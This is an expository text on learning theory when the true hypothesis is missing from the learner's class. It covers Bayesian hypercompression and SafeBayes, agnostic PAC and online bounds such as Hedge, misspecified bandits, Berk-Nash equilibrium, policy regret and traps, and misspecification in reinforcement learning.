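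In their main experiment, the learner predicts a number Y from 50 inputs. A fair coin decides which of two kinds each data point is. In the first kind, the inputs are random, and Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise with a variance of 1/20. In the second kind, all the inputs and Y are exactly zero. The learner averages over 51 linear models, which use from 0 to 50 of the inputs, and its prior favours the smaller ones. Every model assumes that the noise has the same variance at every point. This is false, since half of the points have no noise, but it is the only thing wrong with the class. The model that uses only the first four inputs can represent the correct formula for predicting Y and the correct average noise variance of 1/40.

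Although the zero points lie exactly on the line that the learner should find, the squared error of standard Bayesian averaging over 30 runs was about three times that of the best model until the learner had seen about 100 points. The learner gave most of its weight to models with too many inputs and was overconfident about its own accuracy. It recovered with more data, but recovery took longer when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the number of available inputs to 100. In control runs, where the noise really was the same everywhere, Bayesian averaging performed excellently with 50 inputs and equally well with 100.

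The surviving inequality holds throughout this experiment. It limits the learner's expected total log loss to that of the best model plus a term that grows like 3 ln n, which is about 14 after 100 points. For a single linear model, a log loss close to the minimum implies a squared error close to the minimum, but this is not true of a mixture of linear models. One model must use the same noise variance for both kinds of point, whereas a collection of complicated models can agree closely at zero and disagree elsewhere. The average of their predictions is then narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, which matches the real noise better than any one model can. The mixture can therefore have a lower log loss than the best single model, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call *hypercompression*. The models in the mixture can still be individually poor, and an estimate based on them is then poor too.

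The effect cannot arise if the class is *convex*, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. For ordinary regression, convexity would require allowing the noise to follow any mixture of bell curves, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

Their design is extreme, and they call it "evilly chosen". The effect shrinks if the easy points have a little scatter, and one widely used prior avoids it until the share of easy points increases. Several non-Bayesian methods for choosing between models, including standard forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems on the same data. Grünwald and van Ommen say that more study is needed to learn whether anything similar happens with real data. In an earlier paper, Grünwald and John Langford had proved that a Bayesian learner can fail to recover at all in a more artificial problem of sorting items into classes. The regression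 experiments suggest, but do not prove, that the same could happen with an unlimited number of inputs.

### Learning more slowly

One repair is to make the learner trust each observation less. A *tempered posterior* raises the probability that each hypothesis gave the data to a power η, the *learning rate*, before multiplying it by the prior weight:

w(ν | x, η) ∝ w(ν) ν(x)^η.

The symbol ∝ means the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the weights never change.

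For the fair coin, a learning rate of η = 0.1 lowers the odds after a gap of 8 from 65,536 to 1 to about 3 to 1, and the learner's probability for the leading outcome from almost 0.8 to 0.65. But the gap keeps growing, and after 10,000 flips it averages 80, which brings the odds back to about 65,000 to 1. A fixed learning rate therefore only postpones the false certainty. It also slows learning when the truth is in the class. If the real bias is 0.8, a learner with η = 0.1 needs about ten times as many flips as an ordinary Bayesian to reach the same odds.

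The best learning rate depends on the source, which the learner does not know, so Grünwald's *SafeBayes* algorithm estimates a rate from the data. For each candidate rate in a list, it goes through the data in order, forms a tempered posterior from the earlier points, and scores that posterior on the next point. The score is the expected log loss of predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. SafeBayes then uses the rate with the lowest total score.

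A more conventional Bayesian approach would choose the learning rate by scoring the averaged prediction instead. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, this tended to choose a rate near 1 and did not improve the estimates, because hypercompression makes the averaged prediction score well. Scoring single hypotheses penalises a posterior spread over models that disagree with one another.

In the regression experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as many points to reach a given squared error when the noise assumption was false as when it was true. This is roughly what one would expect from a good method, since half of the points in the false case carry almost no information. When the assumption was true, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayesian averaging in the main experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen tested four versions. One was not competitive, and none of the other three was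 clearly the best. The method also takes more computation, since the learner has to recompute its posterior at every data point for every candidate rate.

Grünwald had proved in 2012 that a version of SafeBayes, which averages the posteriors from all the rounds, concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. The proof assumes that the probabilities any two hypotheses give the same observation never differ by more than a fixed factor. Bell-curve noise violates this assumption, so the theorem does not cover the regression experiment. Even where the theorem applies, the learner only gets as close to the truth as its class allows. A learner who considers only biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and watches a coin with bias 0.6 ends up with 0.8 at any fixed learning rate above zero.

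## Learning guarantees that do not assume the truth is in the class

A learner that only predicts can have a guarantee that holds whatever produces its data, if the guarantee compares the learner with the best hypothesis in its class instead of with the truth. Learning theorists call such a guarantee *agnostic*. The log-loss inequality that holds without realizability is one example. Similar results for other ways of scoring predictions, such as counting mistakes, show what a learner loses without realizability.

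### Learning from random examples

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of a shopper learning to predict whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness. The shopper buys papayas at random, tastes them, and then chooses a rule from a given class, such as "tasty if the colour and softness each fall within a certain range". Each rule is a hypothesis, and it only has to label each papaya as tasty or not. Its *error* is the probability that it mislabels a new papaya from the same source. The class is realizable if one of its rules has an error of zero.

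In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the learner must reach a target error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (The symbol δ, which stood for a distance earlier, is now the allowed chance of failure.) The simplest method is to pick a hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. If the class has N hypotheses and one of them is perfect, this method needs at most

ln(N/δ) / ε

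examples. With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 199. The proof considers a bad hypothesis, one whose error is above 0.05. The chance that it labels 199 random examples correctly is below 0.95^199, or about 0.00004. There are at most 1,000 bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them gets through is below 0.05. The perfect hypothesis always gets through, so the learner has something good to pick.

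Real papayas may not follow any such rule, since two fruits of the same colour and softness can taste different. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) credits the agnostic version of the problem to David Haussler and to Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie. The learner's error must now be within ε of the error of the best hypothesis in the class. Picking the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes still works, but the bound becomes

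2 ln(2N/δ) / ε²,

which is 8,478 examples for the same numbers. With that many examples, every hypothesis's measured error is probably within ε/2 of its true error. The learner's choice can then be worse than the best hypothesis by at most ε, half from overrating the one it picked and half from underrating the best one.

| ε | Examples if a hypothesis is perfect | Examples with no assumption about the truth |
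|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 199 | 8,478 |
| 0.025 | 397 | 33,910 |
| 0.01 | 991 | 211,933 |

The square in 1/ε² comes from comparing error rates. If a perfect hypothesis exists, one mistake is enough to reject any other hypothesis. Otherwise the learner may have to distinguish an error rate of 0.30 from one of 0.35. On 100 examples, the measured rate typically differs from the true rate by about 0.046. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a learner needs four times as many examples to detect a difference half as large.

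The noise also shrinks when the error is close to zero, so learning should need fewer examples when the class contains a nearly perfect hypothesis. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, work out how the unavoidable excess error depends on the best hypothesis's error τ and the number of examples n. It is proportional to √(τ/n) + 1/n, leaving out factors for the size of the class and the confidence level. The square root term disappears when τ is zero, but no learner can avoid it when τ is large.

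A learner can need the larger number of examples even when the labels contain no noise. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which a fixed rule outside the class determines every label. If the hypotheses can disagree with one another on an unlimited number of inputs, the learner still needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². If no two hypotheses disagree on more than D inputs, roughly D^(1/3)/ε examples are enough for a class of fixed complexity, because the learner can memorize the labels it has seen. For some classes the factor D^(1/3) is unavoidable. To prove this, the paper labels each of many rare inputs with one flip of a slightly biased coin and keeps those labels fixed. The labels are then deterministic, but a learner can't predict unseen ones any better than if they were noise.

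### Infinite classes

If N is infinite, these bounds are infinite too. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure of a class's size. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those labels. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Rules of the form "tasty if softer than a" have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule can reject the softer of two papayas and accept the firmer one. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, and upright rectangles in a plane have a VC dimension of 4. The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but one class built from sine waves has a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

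The VC dimension, d, replaces ln N in the bounds. Up to constant factors, *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) gives the number of examples that the best learner needs as

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε  if a hypothesis is perfect, and  (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²  otherwise.

Assuming that a perfect hypothesis exists reduces the number of examples needed, but it does not make more classes learnable. With or without that assumption, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

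Including the truth in a class does not make the class learnable if its VC dimension is infinite. For every m, such a class shatters some set of 2m inputs. If the learner sees m examples from that set, at least half of the inputs remain unseen, and every labelling of them fits some hypothesis in the class. So for any learner, there is a source that some hypothesis in the class labels perfectly, but on which the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The class of all possible rules over an infinite set of inputs has this problem, even though it always contains the truth.

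The agnostic version makes no assumption about how labels relate to inputs, but it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, tries to relax that assumption by letting the data come from any member of a *credal set*, a convex set of probability distributions. He requires only that some hypothesis be perfect under at least one member. The first step of the usual proof then fails, because that hypothesis can make mistakes on examples from another member. Cuzzolin proposes stronger conditions that would repair this step but leaves the full bound to later work.

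### Halving

Online learning drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. On each round the learner receives a question, predicts yes or no, and then sees the right answer. An adversary may choose the questions and answers, and may react to what the learner has done so far. In this setting, people often call the hypotheses *experts*.

Suppose there are 1,000 experts and one of them is always right. The *halving algorithm* follows the majority of the experts that have not yet made a mistake. Each time the majority is wrong, the algorithm eliminates at least half of the remaining experts. After nine mistakes only the perfect expert can be left, so the algorithm never makes a tenth. A learner that instead follows any one expert with a clean record may make 999 mistakes.

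Halving is a special case of Bayesian updating. If each expert gives its answers a probability of 1 and all start with equal weight, an expert's weight drops to zero at its first mistake and the remaining experts keep equal weights. The same limit of log₂ N mistakes applies to a Bayesian who predicts a deterministic source. Halving also has the same weakness as Bayesian updating, because if every expert makes a mistake at some point, none is left to follow.

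### Cover's example

Without a perfect expert, the aim is low regret, here the learner's number of mistakes minus that of the best expert. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) gives a proof, attributed to Thomas Cover, that no deterministic learner can guarantee low regret. There are two experts, one that always predicts yes and one that always predicts no. In each round, the adversary works out what the learner will predict and declares the opposite correct. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has made 10,000 mistakes. One of the two answers was correct in at least half of the rounds, so the better expert has made at most 5,000 mistakes, and the regret is at least 5,000. However long this continues, the regret is at least half the number of rounds.

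The learner can escape this by randomizing its predictions. The adversary may still know the learner's method and all its past coin flips, but it must choose the answer before the current flip. If the learner says yes with probability one half, its expected loss is half a point whichever answer the adversary picks. A small change in a deterministic learner's opinion can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, whereas a randomized learner's expected loss changes only as much as its probabilities do.

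Deterministic learners can still have a weaker guarantee. Weighted voting makes at most slightly more than twice as many mistakes as the best expert, plus a multiple of ln N, where N is the number of experts. Cover's example shows that no deterministic learner can improve on the factor of two.

### Hedge

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced a randomized algorithm called *Hedge* in the 1990s. It gives each of the N experts a weight of 1/N to start with. On each round, it picks an expert at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows that expert's advice. It then sees the loss ℓ of every expert, a number between 0 and 1, and updates all the weights by the rule

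new weight = old weight × exp(−ηℓ),

where η is again a learning rate. An expert's weight therefore depends only on its total loss so far. The table shows three experts with η = 0.5, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1. Expert A is wrong on round 2, B on rounds 1 and 3, and C on every round.

| Rounds so far | A | B | C | Experts left under halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | A, B, C |
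| 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 | A |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | none |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | none |

The proof of Hedge's guarantee starts like the one for Bayes mixtures, with the best expert in place of the truth. If we leave the weights unscaled, their sum starts at 1. After T rounds, it is still at least as large as the best expert's own weight, exp(−ηL*)/N, where L* is that expert's total loss. On each round, the sum also falls to at most exp(−ηa + η²/8) times its previous value, where a is Hedge's expected loss on that round. Together these facts imply that Hedge's total expected loss exceeds L* by at most

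(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A higher learning rate makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz states:

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.074 and the regret is at most about 186, or 0.019 a round. Over a million rounds, the regret is at most about 1,858, or 0.0019 a round. A learner that doesn't know T in advance can start with a small guess, then double it and restart each time it reaches that number of rounds. This increases the regret bound by only a constant factor.

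No other algorithm can guarantee much less regret than Hedge. If the answers are fair coin flips, every learner makes 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds. The numbers of heads and tails differ by about 80 on average, so the better of "always heads" and "always tails" makes about 4,960 mistakes on average. Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about 40, while Hedge's expected regret with two experts is at most 59.

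### Hedge and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is Hedge's update with log loss and η = 1, because the probability a hypothesis gave to an observation is the exponential of minus its log loss. Each observation multiplies the sum of the weights by exactly the mixture's probability for it, so the ηT/8 term disappears and the learner does not need a small learning rate. The remaining bound is ln N, which is the ln(1/w) bound for equal prior weights.

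When the learner counts mistakes instead, the ηT/8 term remains, so η has to be small. The update then has the same form as a tempered posterior, but its learning rate falls as the horizon grows. When a fair coin's heads and tails counts differ by 80 after 10,000 flips, the Bayesian with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 has odds of about 10^48 to 1, while Hedge, with η set for 10,000 rounds, has odds of about 7 to 1 between "always heads" and "always tails". Hedge's weights record past losses, not the probability that an expert is right, so its guarantee doesn't require any expert to be right.

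### Infinite classes online

For infinite classes, the online counterpart of the VC dimension is the *Littlestone dimension*, after Nick Littlestone. Suppose a questioner chooses each question based on the learner's earlier predictions and declares every prediction wrong. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds for which the questioner can do this, whatever the learner predicts, with some hypothesis in the class still fitting all the declared answers. When some hypothesis in the class is perfect, the best deterministic learner can guarantee at most this many mistakes, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer.

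Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. Each round, the questioner asks about the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still be, then declares the learner's prediction wrong. This halves the range but always leaves infinitely many possible thresholds. After 20 rounds, the learner has made 20 mistakes and the range is about a millionth of its original width. A shopper can learn a threshold rule by tasting a few dozen random papayas, but a learner facing this questioner keeps making mistakes however many rounds are played.

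As with random examples, the same classes are learnable whether or not we assume that some hypothesis is perfect. With no assumption about the truth, a randomized learner can bring its regret per round toward zero exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Ben-David and colleagues show that if the answers follow a fixed rule and no two hypotheses disagree on more than D inputs, the regret is at most proportional to D, however long the game lasts.

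### The cost in computation

Agnostic learning can also take far more computation. In the papaya problem, if some rectangle labels all the examples correctly, the learner can draw the smallest rectangle around the tasty ones, which takes time proportional to the number of features times the number of examples. If no rectangle is perfect, the learner must find the one with the fewest mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David report that this problem is NP-hard as the number of features grows, so no algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the number of features and examples unless P = NP. With 20 features, up to 40 examples determine a rectangle, and a search that tried every set of 40 from 10,000 examples would have to check about 10^112 sets.

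The same gap exists for *halfspaces*, the classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. Linear programming quickly finds a halfspace that fits every example, if there is one, but finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard.

These hardness results apply to learners that must output a rectangle or a halfspace. A learner that may output a different kind of rule sometimes avoids the difficulty. For halfspaces this freedom probably does not help in general, but the evidence relies on the unproven assumption that certain random logic problems are hard.

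### When the best hypothesis is bad

An agnostic guarantee is weak if every hypothesis in the class has high error. If the best of 1,000 hypotheses has an error of 0.40, then 8,478 examples bring the learner's error to at most 0.45 with 95% probability. More examples bring this bound closer to 0.40, but never below it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide a learner's error into two parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best hypothesis in the class, and the *estimation error* is the additional error of the hypothesis the learner chooses. Only the estimation error shrinks with more data. A larger class can reduce the approximation error, and for finite classes it requires relatively few extra examples. At ε = 0.05, going from 1,000 hypotheses to a million raises the agnostic bound from 8,478 examples to 14,004. Even the class of all programs up to 10,000 bits long, which they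 use as an illustration, needs only about 5.5 million examples. But a learner that checks every hypothesis would have to run about 2^10,000 programs.

### Conditions that hold for predictors

The proofs for Hedge and for random examples rely on features of prediction that may be absent when an agent acts. Researchers in agnostic reinforcement learning try to obtain similar guarantees for this setting.

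Regret that depends on N only through √(ln N) requires the learner to score every hypothesis in each round. Tasting one papaya tests all the shopper's rules, including those that would have rejected the fruit. Someone choosing between slot machines sees only what the chosen machine pays, and must play the others to learn about them. Regret can still grow more slowly than the number of rounds in that case, but it depends on √N instead of √(ln N).

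Hedge's inequality may also mean very little when the losses depend on the learner's past choices. It still holds, but it scores each expert against the moves the opponent actually made, even if the opponent would have responded differently to that expert. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. If the opponent copies the learner's previous move, a learner that always defects soon earns 1 a round. Cooperating on any of those rounds would have earned 0, because the opponent was defecting, so the learner has no regret compared with the expert "always cooperate". But a learner that had cooperated from the start would have earned 3 a round.

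Finally, the learner must be able to recover from its mistakes. A wrong prediction loses at most one point and does not affect the next round. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explanatory essay, describes two environments in which the learner cannot recover from its first action. In one, a certain first action leads to the lowest possible loss on every later round and the alternative leads to the highest. In the other, the consequences are reversed. Whatever the learner does first, it has high regret in at least one of them, even though its class contains both.

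## Why a missing hypothesis hurts agents that act more than predictors

The conditions that agnostic guarantees rely on can all fail for an agent. It sees only the result of the action it took, its earlier actions affect what it faces next, and some of its mistakes may be permanent. The first problem alone can keep a Bayesian agent on the wrong action forever when its hypotheses are all false.

### Stuck on the worse arm

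A slot machine has two arms, and each pull pays 1 or 0. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.9. The agent considers only two hypotheses about the machine, both false. The table also gives each hypothesis's KL divergence from the truth on each arm, in nats (the units of log loss with natural logarithms).

| | A pays | B pays | Divergence on A | Divergence on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
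| Truth | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A-favouring hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.551 |
| B-favouring hypothesis | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.368 |

The agent pulls whichever arm has the higher expected payout under its current weights. If w is the weight on the A-favouring hypothesis, the agent expects 0.3 + 0.3w from arm A and 0.5 − 0.1w from arm B, so it pulls A whenever w is above one half.

Suppose the agent starts by pulling A. Each pull that pays multiplies the odds for the A-favouring hypothesis by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each pull that doesn't multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. The two results are equally likely, so the log odds rise by an average of 0.067 nats a pull (0.087 − 0.020). If 50 out of 100 pulls pay, the odds grow by a factor of about 800. The agent becomes more confident that A is the better arm, so it keeps pulling A and never finds out what B pays.

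A run of bad luck can still bring the odds back to even, and the agent then tries B. If the odds are r to 1, the probability that this ever happens is at most r^(−0.34). (Here 0.34 is the number s for which 2^(−s) and (7/4)^s average to 1, so that the odds raised to the power −s stay constant on average.) At odds of 10 to 1, the agent has at least a 54% chance of pulling A forever, and at 1,000 to 1 the chance is above 90%. Each of those pulls earns 0.4 less on average than a pull of B.

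Pulling B is also self-confirming. Each pull moves the log odds towards the B-favouring hypothesis by an average of 0.183 nats, and an agent that believes that hypothesis pulls B. The agent then earns 0.9 a round while expecting 0.5, so its predictions are much worse than on A, where it expects 0.6 and gets 0.5. An agent that judged its model by how well it predicts would have less reason to doubt the model on A, the worse arm.

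The lock-in requires both partial feedback and a missing hypothesis. If the agent saw both arms' rewards every round, the evidence from B would outweigh the evidence from A, and the agent would settle on the B-favouring hypothesis and choose the better arm. Adding the true pair (0.5, 0.9) to the class would also prevent the lock-in. Suppose the true pair's prior odds relative to the A-favouring hypothesis are 1 to 100. The true pair fits arm A better by 0.020 nats a pull, so after about 190 pulls of A its odds reach 1 to 2 in a typical run, and B starts to look like the better arm.

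### Berk-Nash equilibrium

For a passive learner, the data determine which hypothesis is nearest to the truth. For the agent at the slot machine, the answer depends on which arm it pulls. The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, built a theory of misspecified agents around this dependence. They measure the distance between a hypothesis h and the truth by

K(σ, h) = Σ σ(a) D(a, h),

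where σ(a) is how often the agent takes action a and D(a, h) is the divergence on that action. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, the agent's strategy σ is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs give weight only to hypotheses with the smallest K under that same strategy. Always pulling A while believing the A-favouring hypothesis meets both conditions, and so does always pulling B while believing the B-favouring one. There is also an unstable equilibrium in which the agent pulls B 27% of the time and gives the two hypotheses equal weight.

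Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, under mild conditions on the hypotheses. They also prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian agents converges, it converges to one of these equilibria. The theorem does not determine which one, and in the slot machine example it depends on luck.

The 27% matters for exploration. If some outside rule forces the agent to pull B on one round in ten, its log odds for the A-favouring hypothesis still rise by 0.042 nats a round. The agent goes on believing that B pays 40% of the time, although about 90% of its pulls of B pay. No hypothesis in the class fits both arms, so the agent keeps the one that fits its usual arm. Esponda and Pouzo stress that misspecified beliefs can depend on the agent's own behaviour even if it never stops experimenting. Older work instead studied agents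 whose model is correct but who stop exploring because it gives up reward.

Misspecified beliefs can also lead to actions whose results contradict them. In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10, and sells 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher. It believes that sales fall linearly with price, but the range of lines it considers excludes the correct one. When it charges 2, the line that fits best predicts sales of 10 units at the higher price, for revenue of 100 rather than 68, so it raises the price. It then sells only 2 units, and every line that fits this result predicts revenue of at least 53 at the lower price, so it lowers the price again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges 2 about 97% of the time.

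### Scoring actions without a model of them

An agent that sees only the chosen action's result can still have agnostic guarantees, because by randomizing it can estimate what each arm pays without any hypothesis about payouts. Suppose arm B pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and the agent pulls it with probability 0.1. When the agent pulls B, it records the payout divided by 0.1, and otherwise it records a zero for B. The expected value of these numbers is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9, which is B's true average payout. This method, called *importance weighting*, is noisy. Each recorded number has a standard deviation of about 2.9, compared with 0.3 for the payout itself. But after 10,000 rounds the estimate is usually within about 0.03 of the truth, which is easily accurate enough to tell the two arms apart.

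*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to decisions that depend on context, such as choosing an advertisement after seeing some facts about a visitor. It compares the agent with the best policy in a given class, even if that policy is poor, and assumes nothing about the form of the rewards. The algorithm chooses the policy with the best importance-weighted score after penalizing noisy estimates. If the class has a fixed number of parameters and the best policy stands out clearly enough, regret grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

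In that setting each round starts afresh. An agent whose earlier actions affect later rounds needs a different notion of regret.

### Policy regret

In the cooperation game, the learner that always defects has no regret against "always cooperate", although it would have earned more by cooperating from the start. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define a kind of regret that counts this loss. Let f_t be the loss on round t, which may depend on all the actions X₁, …, X_t taken so far, and let y be some alternative action. Ordinary regret is the sum over rounds of

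f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y).

The second term keeps the learner's actual history and changes only the current action. Arora and colleagues define *policy regret* using the history that y would have produced:

f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − f_t(y, …, y).

The two definitions of regret agree when the opponent ignores the learner's actions. If the opponent reacts to them, a learner can keep its ordinary regret low by repeatedly provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad. Arora and colleagues write that such a learner is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

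### Why traps make the guarantee impossible

A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover the value it lost by entering. Arora and colleagues use one to prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The adversary knows the learner's method, so it can find an action y that the learner has a positive probability of choosing on the first round. It sets the first loss to 0, and if the learner chose y, it sets every later loss to 1 whatever the learner does. Otherwise, every later loss is 0.

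With two actions, the adversary can always find one for which p is at least one half. After 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected loss is about 5,000 or more, while a learner that always chose the other action would have lost nothing. The ordinary regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss on each round. Randomization defeats the adversary in Cover's example, but here it helps only by reducing p, and it cannot make p small for both actions.

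Arora and colleagues recover a guarantee by assuming that the adversary forgets. If its response depends only on the learner's last m actions, the learner can choose an action with an ordinary algorithm, repeat it for a block of τ rounds, and then give the algorithm the average loss of the block. Only the first m rounds of each block reflect the previous action. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret compared with any single repeated action is at most

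τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Suppose R(J) = √J, the game lasts a million rounds, and the opponent copies the learner's last move, so that m = 1. With blocks of 100 rounds, the bound is 20,100, or about 0.02 a round. In the cooperation game, this learner would learn that repeated cooperation earns more than repeated defection. A forgetful adversary cannot set a trap, because its punishment ends after m rounds. Arora and colleagues compare their assumption to a condition that Ryabko and Hutter used in 2008 to prove that an agent can eventually learn any environment that allows it to recover quickly from mistakes.

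### Failing outside the class without a trap

A class of environments is *learnable* if some way of choosing policies brings the regret towards zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient. Excluding traps makes learning possible when the true environment is in the class, but it does not help an agent whose class lacks the true environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows with simple examples that a policy that learns a class may behave absurdly outside it.

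In one example, one action always gives less reward than the other, and the agent's class contains only slot machines, whose results depend only on the current action. One policy takes the worse action as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better action when the pattern first breaks. In a slot machine the pattern soon breaks, so the policy takes the worse action fewer than 2.2 times on average, whatever the machine's probabilities, and therefore learns the class. In a world that really does alternate, it takes the worse action forever. Enlarging the class to all environments with finitely many hidden states, any of which the agent can reach from any other, prevents this failure. But a policy that learns the larger class can make the same mistake on another regular sequence, such as one with a 1 at each position not divisible by a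 square larger than 1 and a 0 everywhere else.

A Bayes-optimal policy avoids some of these mistakes. If all its hypotheses hold that actions do not affect observations, and at least one of them allows every finite sequence of observations, it never takes an action that is worse whatever happens. An agent that thinks its actions might affect observations lacks this guarantee. The essay describes one that starts to receive messages in Morse code, which promise a long run of rewards if it keeps taking the worse action until a certain round. When that round comes, the rewards do not arrive and a new message makes another promise. Under some priors, each message favours a hypothesis that the agent has not yet tested, so it obeys for a substantial fraction of its life. This can happen even though none of its hypotheses contains a trap and the class is learnable. The essay acknowledges that such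 a prior looks contrived.

### Models that are only slightly wrong

All these examples involve badly wrong hypotheses. Roughly speaking, a predictor with a nearly correct model loses only a little, but an agent with such a model can lose much more if it has to find a good action among many.

Du, Kakade and colleagues found the problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error (*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, 2019). Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz reduced it to a simple search (*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, 2019). Each of k actions has a list of d numbers, its *features*, and the learner knows that some linear formula in the features predicts every reward to within ε. The learner can try any action and see its exact reward.

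Their hard case gives each of k actions a feature vector of length 1, with any two vectors almost perpendicular. One action has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. The linear formula whose coefficients are the good action's features predicts exactly 1 for that action and between −ε and ε for every other. So whichever action is the good one, some linear formula has error at most ε. But each failed trial eliminates only one action, so the learner needs (k + 1)/2 trials on average to find the good one. With ε = 0.1 and a million actions, about 11,000 features are enough for this construction, and the learner needs about 500,000 trials.

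A learner that accepts a larger shortfall needs far fewer trials. Lattimore and colleagues prove that it can find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best by trying only about 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen actions. With 50 features and ε = 0.01, about 290 trials find an action within 0.22 of the best, however many actions there are. That shortfall can be 22 times the model's error. A supervised learner, which is scored on average over random cases, avoids this factor. Its expected squared error after n examples is of the order d/n + ε², so more data bring it down to the model's own error. The agent is worse off because the highest-reward action it is searching for may be exactly the one the model gets wrong.

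Over time this becomes a permanent cost. For n rounds with noisy rewards, Lattimore and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times

√(d n log(nk)) + ε n √d log n.

The first term becomes negligible per round, as in Hedge's bound, but the second does not. Terms like the second still appear in recent work. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) adds a term proportional to the model's error times the number of episodes and describes it as unavoidable in general. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) has a separate misspecification term that grows linearly with time.

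Decisions in sequence can magnify the error further. Suppose an agent's estimate of the best achievable value from each state is wrong by at most ε, and the agent always takes the action that looks best by that estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates a bound that Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved in 1994. A poor choice loses at most 2γε on the spot, and the agent may repeat the loss at every later step, so its total shortfall L satisfies L ≤ 2γε + γL, or

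L ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the factor is 198, so an error of 1% allows a shortfall of up to 198%. The bound, which the survey calls "pessimistic but finite", gives no real protection here.

That bound assumes that the agent already has its estimates. Du and colleagues study how many episodes of H steps it needs to find a good policy. They prove that the number can grow exponentially in H even if linear formulas in d features predict the value of every policy with an error of order √(H/d). This holds even if the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state and lacks only the rewards. By contrast, Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy had shown in 2013 that a polynomial number of episodes is enough for deterministic systems whose optimal value is exactly linear. Under the assumptions of Du and colleagues, few samples would be enough if the data came from a fixed distribution. But the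 agent has to choose which situations to learn about, and to choose well it would already need to know which ones a good policy reaches.

### Agnostic reinforcement learning

Instead of modelling the world, an agent could aim only to do nearly as well as the best policy in some class Π. This is the aim of agnostic PAC learning, and ε is now the allowed shortfall from the best policy in Π. Here "realizable" means that Π contains an optimal policy.

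Suppose a combination lock takes 20 choices between two buttons and gives a reward of 1 only if all 20 are correct. There are 2^20, or about a million, policies, one for each sequence of choices. With a million classification rules, 14,004 random examples are enough to find one whose accuracy is within 0.05 of the best, because each example tests every rule. But a failed attempt at the lock rules out only one sequence, so the learner needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

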